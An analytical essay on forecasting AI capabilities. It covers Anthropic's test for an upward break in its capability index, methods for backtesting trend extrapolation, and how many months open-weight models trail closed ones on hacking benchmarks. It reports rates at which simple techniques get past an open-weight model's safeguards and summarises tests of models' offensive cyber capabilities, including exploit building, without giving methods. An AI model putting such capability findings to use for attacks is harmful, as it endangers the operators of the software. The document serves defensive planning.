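Anthropic began using a similar test with Claude Mythos Preview. The company's policy sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research, and one way to cross it is for that automation to dramatically accelerate progress. Anthropic explains in the model's system card that it added its own test results to Epoch AI's method to make the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. The index draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal.

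Anthropic takes the best score for each of its own models, keeps only those that set a new record, and divides the slope of the trend after a breakpoint by the slope before it. It repeats this with the breakpoint at each of the three models before the newest. For Mythos Preview, the ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

Most of that range can come from dividing the same jump by different lengths of time. A comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes figures from the later card for Claude Opus 4.7, which put the old slope at 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead. If the two preceding models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, had both been exactly on the line, the index would have risen 8.1 points in the 61 days between the releases of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. That is a rate of 48 points a year, or 3.6 times the old slope.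 Measured from the release of Opus 4.5, the index would have risen 10.8 points in 134 days, which is a rate of 29 points a year, or 2.2 times the old slope.

Anthropic made two useful checks. It removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the ratio was stable. It also refitted the index as it would have looked at each earlier release date, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. The greatest uncertainty came from the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could have raised or lowered Mythos Preview's score. Few benchmarks were hard enough to match the model's capability, which also widened the error bars.

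Anthropic concluded that the trend had bent upward but that AI had not caused the change. Staff attributed the gains to human research done without much help from models. Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail about this research but considered that detail too sensitive to publish. The test is also retrospective, so a steep rise up to Mythos Preview could reflect only the help from earlier models in building it.

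By September 2026, three more record-setters favoured a level shift.

| Model | Release | AECI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 |

The index rose by 2.5 points in 84 days. That is about 11 points a year, which is close to the old slope. If the slope had stayed at even 1.86 times its old value, the index would have risen by 5.8 points. Anthropic therefore describes the Mythos Preview jump as a one-time event that shifted the trend line up. The intervals are wide enough that this conclusion could still change.

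### Why the two indices can disagree

A company's own frontier can jump while the industry's barely moves. In Epoch AI's data, Opus 4.6 was 2.2 points below the reasoning line in February 2026. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, relays an outside estimate that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on the public index, 1.5 points above the line in April. The apparent sharp break on Anthropic's chart was therefore partly Anthropic catching up with the industry.

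The estimate converts Anthropic's own figures to Epoch AI's scale, as a commenter on the essay pointed out, so it is not independent evidence. Todd adds that the estimate is probably slightly too high, because Anthropic had anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The two indexes also use different benchmarks. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and long agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch AI's. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its index. Anthropic's mix of tasks may be more relevant to forecasting autonomous work, but outsiders can't reproduce its index.

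### Competing explanations for the faster pace

The industry-wide acceleration since 2024 has three main explanations, and they imply different forecasts.

| Explanation | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| A lasting faster rate | Progress stays on the steeper line |
| A one-time gain from scaling reinforcement learning | The old slope returns, from a higher level |
| A measurement artefact | Progress looks fast only on tasks that developers train for |

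The argument for a one-time gain is that reinforcement learning can't keep taking a larger share of training compute. If it uses 1% of a developer's training compute and that share grows tenfold a year, it reaches 100% in two years. After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as total training compute. Suppose this scaling makes time horizons double every 3.5 months instead of every seven for two years. Horizons would then be about 11 times as long as the old trend predicted, or two years ahead of it, and would go back to doubling every seven months.

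This explanation requires a boost that lasts for years. A single jump in September 2024, followed by growth at the old rate, would have put the ECI frontier at about 148 in June 2026. But Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, and the frontier had risen in nearly a straight line for 21 months.

Epoch AI's data contain no new record between Fable 5 on 9 June and mid-August. By then the trend line had reached 164.5, but the frontier was still inside the 90% prediction interval, whose lower end was 161.2, so a pause that long was not unusual. METR's time horizons also showed no slowdown by November 2026.

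Even so, the steeper trend could have continued for a new reason. OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling much faster in early 2026, so gains from pretraining may have taken over just as reinforcement learning became harder to scale. AI speeding up AI research could be another reason. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that this speedup inside Anthropic was about 1.9-fold and possibly as much as threefold. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that the threshold had not been crossed. The slope could stay steady despite this speedup if AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic says its use of recent models has been a key factor in maintaining the current rate.

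The apparent acceleration is partly an artefact. WeirdML shows no acceleration, and METR thinks Anthropic may have trained its models specifically for tasks like the NanoGPT speedrun. But a scoring artefact alone would not explain why models can now finish much longer software tasks. The acceleration is probably real for work that a program can check, but it is unproven for other work.

### When to refit

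Suppose an index has been rising by 7 points a year and a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace has just doubled. New models arrive every three months and scatter around the trend with a standard deviation σ of 1.5 points, slightly more than the scatter around Epoch AI's reasoning line. If the new scores land exactly on the faster line, each one multiplies the odds of the faster trend by

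e^(*g*² / 2σ²),

where *g* is the gap between the two lines on that date.

| Months since the break | Gap between the lines | Probability of the faster trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 3 | 1.75 points | 18% |
| 6 | 3.5 points | 77% |
| 9 | 5.25 points | Over 99% |

The calculation considers only two possibilities and treats the errors as independent, so it produces high probabilities from too little data. A level shift would also push the first few models above the old line. The rule below is more cautious, and its cut-offs are matters of judgment.

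| Evidence | What to fit |
|---|---|
| One model above the line | Keep the old trend, and add a second forecast with the line moved up to the new model |
| Two or three models above it, or all from one developer | Weight the old and new trends by their probabilities |
| Four or more from several developers, with better predictions of held-out releases | Refit on models since the break |
| Later models higher than the old line but parallel to it | Keep the old slope and raise the line |

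A known cause, such as a new training method, justifies refitting the trend sooner. Weights should apply to the forecasts, not the slopes. If a threshold is 14 points away, the slow trend reaches it in 24 months and the fast one in 12. Averaging the slopes gives 16 months, which matches neither forecast.

The two possible mistakes have very different consequences. Suppose a developer needs nine months to build safeguards for that threshold and wants to finish just in time. If it plans for the slow trend but the fast one is correct, it starts in month 15 and finishes in month 24, a year after models crossed the threshold. If it plans for the fast trend but the slow one is correct, the safeguards are ready a year early.

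If a year without safeguards is *R* times as costly as a year of having them too early, the developer should start early whenever the probability of the faster trend is above

1 / (1 + *R*).

With *R* = 10, that is 9%. The developer in this example should therefore start work on the early schedule now, even though the slow trend is still 90% likely and remains the best single forecast.

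## Testing extrapolation methods on past data

A trend deserves more weight if the same method would have accurately predicted the results of earlier models. A backtest measures this by fitting the method to data up to a past date and comparing its predictions with later results.

### The procedure

1. Choose a cut-off date and hide every score published after it.
2. Fit the method to the remaining scores.
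3. Predict the hidden scores at fixed lead times, such as six and twelve months.
4. Compare the predictions with the real scores.
5. Move the cut-off forward and repeat.

The usual summary is the root-mean-square error (RMSE). For *n* predictions *ŷ* of actual scores *y*,

RMSE = √( Σ(*ŷ*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)² / *n* ).

Misses of 3 and 9 points give an RMSE of 6.7. This is higher than their average of 6 because squaring gives large misses extra weight.

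A forecasting method's error is hard to interpret without a simple baseline's error for comparison. One baseline, "no change", predicts that the latest record will stand. Another repeats last year's gain, which for percentage scores should be measured in logits. The best Cybench score rose from 35% to 82% during 2025. Adding another 47 points would predict an impossible 129% a year later, whereas repeating the gain in logits predicts 97%.

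METR's time horizons provide a small worked example. METR first published a trend in March 2025, when the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. The table shows predictions from that starting point for two later models that set records. The second baseline repeats the latest gain, from 29 minutes in October 2024 to 50 minutes in February 2025.

| Method | GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | RMSE in doublings |
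|---|---|---|---|
| Actual horizon | 137 minutes | 289 minutes | – |
| No change | 50 | 50 | 2.1 |
| Latest gain repeated | 102 | 164 | 0.7 |
| Seven-month doubling time (trend since 2019) | 87 | 125 | 1.0 |
| Four-month doubling time (trend since 2024) | 127 | 236 | 0.2 |

The long trend was more accurate than assuming no change, but less accurate than the cruder rule of repeating the latest gain. It predicted that models would reach 289 minutes about 17 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release, but they took nine. The four-month trend was the most accurate, although METR had low confidence in it. Two predictions from one cut-off can't show that fits to shorter periods are better in general, and the long trend would have been the most accurate if progress had slowed in 2025.

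### How the future leaks in

A backtest is only fair if the method uses no data from after the cut-off, and it is easy to break that rule by using later revisions of old scores. With its January 2026 suite, METR raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon to about 212 minutes. The four-month trend's prediction of 127 minutes is 40% below that figure, compared with 7% below the original estimate.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models that METR had measured on both the old and new versions of its task suite. One doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). A correct forecast of three doublings on the old suite would seem about 0.6 doublings too low if scored on the new one. METR publishes its data for both versions, so a tester can fit a trend and score its forecasts on the same suite.

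Ability scales can leak later data into a test in a less obvious way. Extending the Epoch Capabilities Index at its recent pace from GPT-5.4 Pro's March 2026 score predicts 162.0 for June, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. This close match may overstate the method's accuracy, because each refit of the index uses every model's results, so later models can change the earlier scores. Refitting the whole scale at each cut-off using only the data available then fixes this, as Anthropic did for its own index. Even without a leak, such a scale can forecast badly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that its forecasts would have underestimated the previous year's progress, and by more when the fit included models from before 2023.

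The choice of benchmarks can also leak information from after the cut-off. Suppose ten benchmarks all have a top score of 10% at the cut-off. A year later, five have reached 50% and five haven't moved. The average gain is 20 points, but developers mostly report the benchmarks on which their models improved, so a tester who uses today's popular benchmarks will see a gain of 40 points. This makes any method that predicts fast progress look more accurate than it is. The tester should instead include every benchmark that met some rule at the cut-off, such as having scores for at least five models.

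Using a language model as the forecaster creates another problem, because its training data may include the results it is asked to predict. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, had Claude estimate the accuracy of AI systems from their names, a few public facts and some sample questions. On seven benchmarks from before Claude's training cutoff, the estimates explained 50–89% of the differences between systems. On eight benchmarks released after the cutoff, estimates made without sample questions ranked the systems little better than sorting them by release date. The missing sample questions may account for some of that drop.

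### Six methods and 38 models

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran the main published backtest of benchmark forecasts for frontier models, in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They took 38 models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks, covering instruction following, hard reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics, graduate-level science, multi-step reasoning and general knowledge. They sorted the models by release date into four roughly equal groups. They fitted each method to the oldest group to predict the second group's results, then to the first two groups to predict the third's, and finally to the first three to predict the fourth's.

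Two of the six methods predict benchmark scores directly from release date or training compute (scaled to correct for overtraining). The other four first predict a general measure of capability, either a model's Chatbot Arena Elo rating or the first principal component of the benchmark scores, and then convert it to a score on the target benchmark.

The two-step method with release dates assumes the same curve as the direct one. If the capability measure is *z* = *ct* + *d* and the score is σ(*ez* + *f*), then

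score = σ(*ect* + *ed* + *f*),

which is an ordinary logistic curve in time. What differs is the data that determine the curve. The direct method uses only the few frontier scores on one benchmark. The two-step method takes the pace of progress from the general measure and fits the S-curve to all the models, including weak ones. For example, suppose the best Elo rating rises by 100 points a year, and the odds of solving a task double with every 50 points. The odds then quadruple in a year, so a score of 20% becomes 50%. A forecaster can estimate this for a new benchmark with only one frontier score, provided that enough weaker models with Elo ratings have taken it.

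The errors for frontier models, where 0.1 means ten percentage points, were:

| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date did best when combined with a general measure of capability. Date helps because the best model available usually improves with time, but it is a poor guide to individual models because weak ones still come out all the time. In a separate test on all models, not just the frontier, date alone predicted scores worst, with an error of 0.146, compared with 0.068 for the principal component.

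Forecasting from compute through Elo did worst, likely because the human votes behind Elo ratings also reflect post-training, which a measure of pretraining compute leaves out.

To guard against data leakage when testing the principal component, Pimpale and colleagues calculated it only from data available at each cut-off and left out the benchmark they were predicting. Leakage is harder to prevent with Elo, because a model's rating depends on which other models are in the pool. If the ratings came from a later snapshot, they contained some information from after the cut-off.

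The results are also weak evidence about long forecasts, because some test windows lasted only two months. On a benchmark that gains 30 points a year, a forecast of no change would be off by at most five points over two months, which is less than the best method's average error of 0.082, or 8.2 points. The published comparison has no such baseline, so it doesn't show that any of the six methods beats a trivial one. Each group also contained only nine or ten models, few of them on the frontier, so the gap between 0.082 and 0.095 could easily be chance.

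### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues chose the date-through-Elo method for their real forecasts, even though it had come second, because Elo ratings were available for almost every frontier model. They forecast scores on Cybench, SWE-bench Verified (500 real software bugs to fix) and RE-Bench (open-ended AI research tasks, where 1 is the level of a human expert). The low-elicitation forecasts assume one simple scaffold. The high-elicitation forecasts also use the best results from public leaderboards.

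| Benchmark and elicitation | Forecast | Closest published result | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, low | 55% | 55%, Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | None, but no newer model listed |
| Cybench, high | 66% | 82%, Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 points too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, low | 54% | 76.8%, Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 points too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, high | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
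| RE-Bench, low | 0.73 | 1.13, Gemini 3 Pro | 0.40 too low |

The high-elicitation results and the RE-Bench figure come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The first Cybench row is from TakeoverBench, and it makes the forecast look more accurate than it was, since Opus 4.5 scored 22 points more than Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's own tests. With Anthropic's later, corrected score of 89% for Opus 4.5, the error in the high-elicitation forecast would be 23 points.

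The closest match for the simple scaffold on SWE-bench Verified is a February 2026 run in which the benchmark's maintainers gave every model the same minimal command-line agent. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists the results.

The RE-Bench comparison is the least fair. The forecast used scores for eight models that METR had tested with little effort on elicitation. Google DeepMind ran only five of the seven tasks, gave Gemini 3 Pro 16 two-hour attempts at each, and counted the best attempt on four of the five tasks, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Some of the 0.40 gap therefore comes from more lenient testing.

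The high-elicitation forecasts were clearly more accurate than assuming no progress and about as accurate as a well-informed crowd. At the end of 2024, the best scores were 35% on Cybench and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Predicting no change from these scores would have given an RMSE of 34 points, compared with 12 for the high-elicitation forecasts. In an AI Digest survey of 421 people, the median forecasts were 62% for Cybench and 88% for SWE-bench Verified, which give an RMSE of 15 points.

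All three benchmarks came out in 2024, so a forecaster could not have assumed that the previous year's gain would repeat, but could have scaled up a gain from a shorter period. Cybench's record had risen from 17.5% to 35% in about four months, a rate of 52 points a year, which predicts a score of 87%. That was closer to the actual result than either the method's forecast or the crowd's, but the 17.5% and 35% scores came from different setups, and one good result for such a crude rule could be luck.

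The forecast that was six points too high in January looks somewhat better when judged by date. With high elicitation, its central date for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified was March 2026. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% that April, according to a comment on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, so the forecast was off by only about a month. Scores had stalled near 81% for several months before jumping, so how accurate a forecast looks can depend on when it is checked.

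The central forecast was that Cybench scores would reach 90% in December 2026, with a 95% interval starting in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93% in Anthropic's February tests, before the interval began. Scores on RE-Bench passed 1 about a year before the central forecast of December 2026, but within the forecast interval of August 2025 to May 2033. That interval is so wide that the forecast is hard to prove wrong and not much help for planning.

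### Was the method wrong, or did the conditions change?

Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts could be too low because they had put little effort into elicitation and had fitted the curves almost entirely to models that predated reasoning training. Both warnings proved right, and the results allow a rough estimate of how much each factor contributed to the error.

On SWE-bench Verified, Pimpale and colleagues' forecast was too low for simple scaffolds but not for elaborate ones. A trend that underestimated models in general should have made both forecasts too low, so the mistake was to assume that simple scaffolds would stay far behind elaborate ones. When Pimpale and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved about 33% of the tasks in their scaffold and 62% in the best public one. They forecast a gap of 33 points for January 2026, but the published results were only four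 points apart. Developers had trained newer models to plan, run tests and retry by themselves, which elaborate scaffolds used to do for them. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% with a minimal scaffold, while Pimpale and colleagues had forecast 90% at that level of elicitation for January 2028.

The Cybench forecast was probably too low because the models themselves improved faster than expected. The high-elicitation forecast was at least 16 points too low, while Sonnet 4.5's scores on the public leaderboard and in Anthropic's setup differ by only five points. There had also been little work on elicitation for Cybench by early 2025, so the forecast's "high" starting scores may have understated what models could do.

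A two-step forecast makes it easier to tell why a benchmark prediction was too low. The tester replaces the predicted Elo rating with the new model's actual rating and reruns the second step. If the benchmark prediction is now right, the error came from the first step, because general capability grew faster than expected. If the prediction is still too low, the benchmark's relationship to general capability has changed, perhaps because developers trained specifically for that skill. The ratings would have to come from a pool that still includes the old models.

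Whatever caused the error, it still counts against the method, because a user who relied on the 66% forecast for Cybench would have been just as unprepared. A warning that a forecast may be too low only helps if forecasters respond by widening the published range or raising the central estimate.

Forecasters also tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the group's scenario put the best SWE-bench Verified score at 85% by mid-2025, when it was actually 74.5%. Pimpale and colleagues also overestimated scores on that benchmark, as did the survey respondents, and both groups underestimated scores on Cybench. When forecasts use the same few scores, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

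### Averages are easier to predict than single tasks

Owen's 2024 study of the BIG-Bench tests, an early attempt to measure predictability, found that training compute could predict the aggregate score but not performance on individual tasks. Averaging explains much of the difference. If a method misses each task's score by 30 points and the misses are independent, its typical error on the average of *n* tasks is

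30 / √*n* points.

Errors that are independent across tasks average out to about 2 points for a collection of 200 tests, 5 for Cybench's 40 tasks, and 12 for the six longest tasks in AISI's hacking suite. Errors that affect every task in the same direction, such as those from an unexpected new training method, don't shrink as tasks are added. With a shared error of 10 points, the total errors become 10, 11 and 16 points.

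Small suites of dangerous tasks are therefore among the hardest things to forecast, and a threshold that depends on a single task is even harder. It is usually better to forecast an ability scale or a larger suite first, then estimate the chance of success on the task that matters.

Newer work suggests that models' overall scores on many benchmarks can be predicted from their scores on others. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest. For 35 of 49 benchmarks, the median error was below 15% of the score. But the hidden scores belonged to models already in the data, so this tested filling gaps rather than forecasting. The method predicted the other 14 benchmarks less well, and the same could be true of a new test of hacking or biology.

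### A backtest for dangerous capabilities

Published backtests on hacking or biology data are hard to find. The closest thing is the record of AISI's hacking trend, which was tested incidentally as new models came out.

A rough check starts from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025. By summer 2026, AISI estimated the frontier at roughly two hours with the same token limit.

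| Method | Prediction for June 2026 | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 16 minutes | 2.9 |
| 8-month doubling time (November 2025 estimate) | 35 minutes | 1.8 |
| 4.7-month doubling time (February 2026 estimate) | 60 minutes | 1.0 |

Both trends predicted better than assuming no change, but they predicted slower change than actually occurred. Only the large differences are meaningful, because the calculation starts from one model instead of the fitted line and the two measurements come from different publications.

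Existing data are enough for a proper test. For hacking, the best source is Lyptus Research's series, which The Decoder describes as running from GPT-2 in 2019 to models from early 2026. A tester could set cut-offs at the end of 2024 and in mid-2025, then predict the longest time horizon six and twelve months later. The test should compare both baselines with an exponential fitted to all earlier models, one fitted only to recent models, and a two-step forecast through a general index refitted at each cut-off. The tester should report errors in doublings and in months, since a developer needs to know how late the warning would have come.

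A test of an extrapolation method needs to use the same task suite for the forecast and the later measurement. Extending the mid-2025 trend from Peters predicts a 50% hacking horizon of 18 minutes for February 2026, while Lyptus measured 3.2 hours for a model released that month. The two studies used different tasks and testing conditions, so this more than tenfold gap is weak evidence about the trend's accuracy.

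METR's data on autonomous work would allow the same test with more models, but not for every method. Costa examined 62 AI systems and found METR horizons for 26 and training compute estimates for 43, but only seven systems had both. Seven is too few to fit a compute curve to some of the models and test it on the rest. The test would be harder still in biology, where Virology Capabilities Test scores go back only to 2025 and have since stalled.

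Even the best of these tests would contain fewer independent results than it seems to. Twelve monthly cut-offs with one-year forecasts produce twelve errors, but neighbouring forecasts cover eleven of the same months. The period from early 2024 to early 2026 holds only two one-year windows that don't overlap, and a single new training method could determine how the extrapolation methods rank in both.

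*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes predicting harmful uplift from benchmark scores, and this method needs a backtest as well. Researchers would fit an equation relating uplift to benchmark scores using trials of older models, predict the result of the newest trial, and check whether the prediction was closer than assuming no change since the previous trial. With only one trial per model generation, it would take years to collect enough data to fit an equation with several benchmarks, so the first versions should use one benchmark or one general index.

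## Estimating how far open-weight models lag

Extrapolating the benchmark trend of the best closed models gives an estimate of when a dangerous capability will first exist. People planning defences also need to know when an open-weight model, which anyone can download, will have the same capability.

The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, filter dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw the model. None of this works once people run the weights on their own machines. Training to refuse harmful requests is stored in the weights, but AISI notes that anyone who has them can often undo it easily. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64–100% of the time and never worked on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic,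 a competitor, but the difference is large.

The lag is therefore the time defenders have to prepare. Anthropic used this time by initially giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

### Months behind and points behind

To measure the lag, a forecaster finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as high as the open-weight model and subtracts its release date from the open-weight model's. On a chart of scores against release dates, the lag is a horizontal distance, and the gap in scores on a given day is a vertical one.

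*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag on a general capability index. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. The lag at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

The estimated lag depends on the dates used. Counting to the release of the weights, which is the right date for assessing misuse, gives 64 days. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the open frontier was then 93 days behind. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model on the company's own service 12 days before the weights came out, and counting to that date gives 52 days.

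If time horizons double every *d* months, a lag of *ℓ* months means that the closed frontier's horizon is longer by a factor of

2^(*ℓ* / *d*).

With AISI's 4.7-month doubling time for hacking, a six-month lag puts open-weight models behind by a factor of 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4. If the doubling time were three months, the same lag would be a factor of four.

The lag of open-weight models can shrink without the gap in skill shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. Taking the midpoints, an eight-month lag with the older doubling time of eight months gives a 2.0-fold gap in skill, and a 5.5-month lag with the newer doubling time of 4.7 months gives a 2.3-fold gap. If the change in doubling time was real, the open-weight models got no closer in skill.

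When a closed model jumps ahead, the score gap widens immediately, but the time lag grows only as months pass without an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed on its general index by an average of four months and 8 points. At the index's usual rate of 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would imply a lag of about seven months, so dividing an average gap by an average slope can give the wrong lag.

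Errors in the scores also make the lag uncertain. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on that index, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5 had passed the lower end more than eight months earlier, and no closed model had yet reached the upper end. The lag is less uncertain than this range implies, because some errors affect open and closed models alike, but the data still don't support estimating it to the day.

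### AISI's comparison of July 2026

AISI tested two candidates for the best open-weight hacking model, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It used the 70-task subset of its narrow hacking tasks: 18 for people with little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. Each model had five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. Both models still matched the same older models when AISI ran the full suite of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, so the small token budget doesn't explain the results.

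The lag was longer on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier when it came out. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore more than seven months, so AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2 but not DeepSeek V4-Pro.

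AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. The closed models that the open-weight models matched all predate the April 2026 jump, so the study could not show how long open-weight models would take to match Mythos Preview.

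Runs with the same token limit also differ in cost. A full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times, so the lag at equal spending may be shorter than the lag at equal tokens.

### Tests against Mythos-class models

Later that month, AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before its weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports gaps in scores but does not estimate the lag in months.

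| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Full control of the target, of 41 flaws | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average steps on The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full completions of The Last Ones, of 10 | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

Opus 4.6, from February, averaged 16 steps, and Mythos Preview, from April, averaged 22. Kimi K3 averaged 17 in late July, which puts it roughly three to six months behind. Kimi K3 never achieved full control of the target, so no lag can be calculated for that measure.

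Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, add that the closed models ran without their system-level safeguards, so they differ from the models the public can use. An open-weight model that trails the frontier could still be the most capable one available to a criminal who can't get past those safeguards.

GLM-5.3 had followed by September. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a more practical test in which the model studied security patches that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

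*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) places GLM-5.3 using Epoch AI's hacking index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that the model's score of 160 falls between those of GPT-5.4 (157, March) and GPT-5.5 (162, April). They count the lag back from October, so it was at least a month shorter when GLM-5.3 was released. They also warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

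The best evidence so far comes from December, when AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 on 9 June, so the lag was about five months, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) reports that both models used the same agent setup and puts the cost at about $42 per successful run.

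Lyptus Research's time-horizon study estimated that GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier, according to 4o4-ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2 as comparable to Opus 4.6 on hacking, but overall only to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025.

| Open-weight model | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Hacking time horizon | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's narrow hacking tasks | 5 |
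| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's narrow hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's hacking index | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Almost 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's overall index | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's hacking index | 6–7, counted from October |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI's three new ranges | 5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka's general index | 2 |

### Catch-ups that have not happened yet

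All but one of the rows in that table describe a level that an open-weight model has already matched. Averaging these cases underestimates the lag because it leaves out slow catch-ups that are still in progress. For example, a level that closed models reached three months ago can enter the average only if an open-weight model matched it within three months.

Suppose closed models reach a new level every two months and a forecaster looks at the record in month 12.

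| Level | Closed model reaches it | Open-weight model matches it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Month 0 | Month 4 | 4 |
| B | Month 2 | Month 7 | 5 |
| C | Month 4 | Month 10 | 6 |
| D | Month 6 | Not yet | More than 6 |
| E | Month 8 | Not yet | More than 4 |
| F | Month 10 | Not yet | More than 2 |

The completed cases average five months. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and their usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, works here. At each lag where a match occurred, the forecaster counts the levels that had gone unmatched for at least that long and calculates the share that stayed unmatched:

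- At four months there are five such levels (all but F), and one gets matched, which leaves 4/5.
- At five months there are three (B, C and D), and one gets matched, which leaves 2/3.
- At six months there are two (C and D), and one gets matched, which leaves 1/2.

Multiplying these shares gives an 80% probability that a level is still unmatched after four months, 53% after five and 27% after six. This puts the median lag at six months instead of five.

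A forecaster who prefers to fit a curve can treat each unfinished case like a score reported only as above a threshold.

Both methods assume that recent levels are no harder to match than earlier ones. A jump at the closed frontier breaks that assumption, so it is best to report the jump separately, with its own lower bound. The cases also aren't independent, because one open-weight release can match several levels at once.

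In July 2026, Mythos Preview had gone unmatched for at least three months, an unfinished case that a list of completed catch-ups would have left out. Fasano and colleagues considered GLM-5.3 similarly able to build complete exploits about five months after Mythos Preview. On Epoch AI's hacking index, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview's score of 165 by late October, after more than six months. If Mythos 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos Preview on simulated networks within about seven months. Open-weight models therefore took roughly five to seven months to match the jump, toward the upper end of AISI's earlier range.

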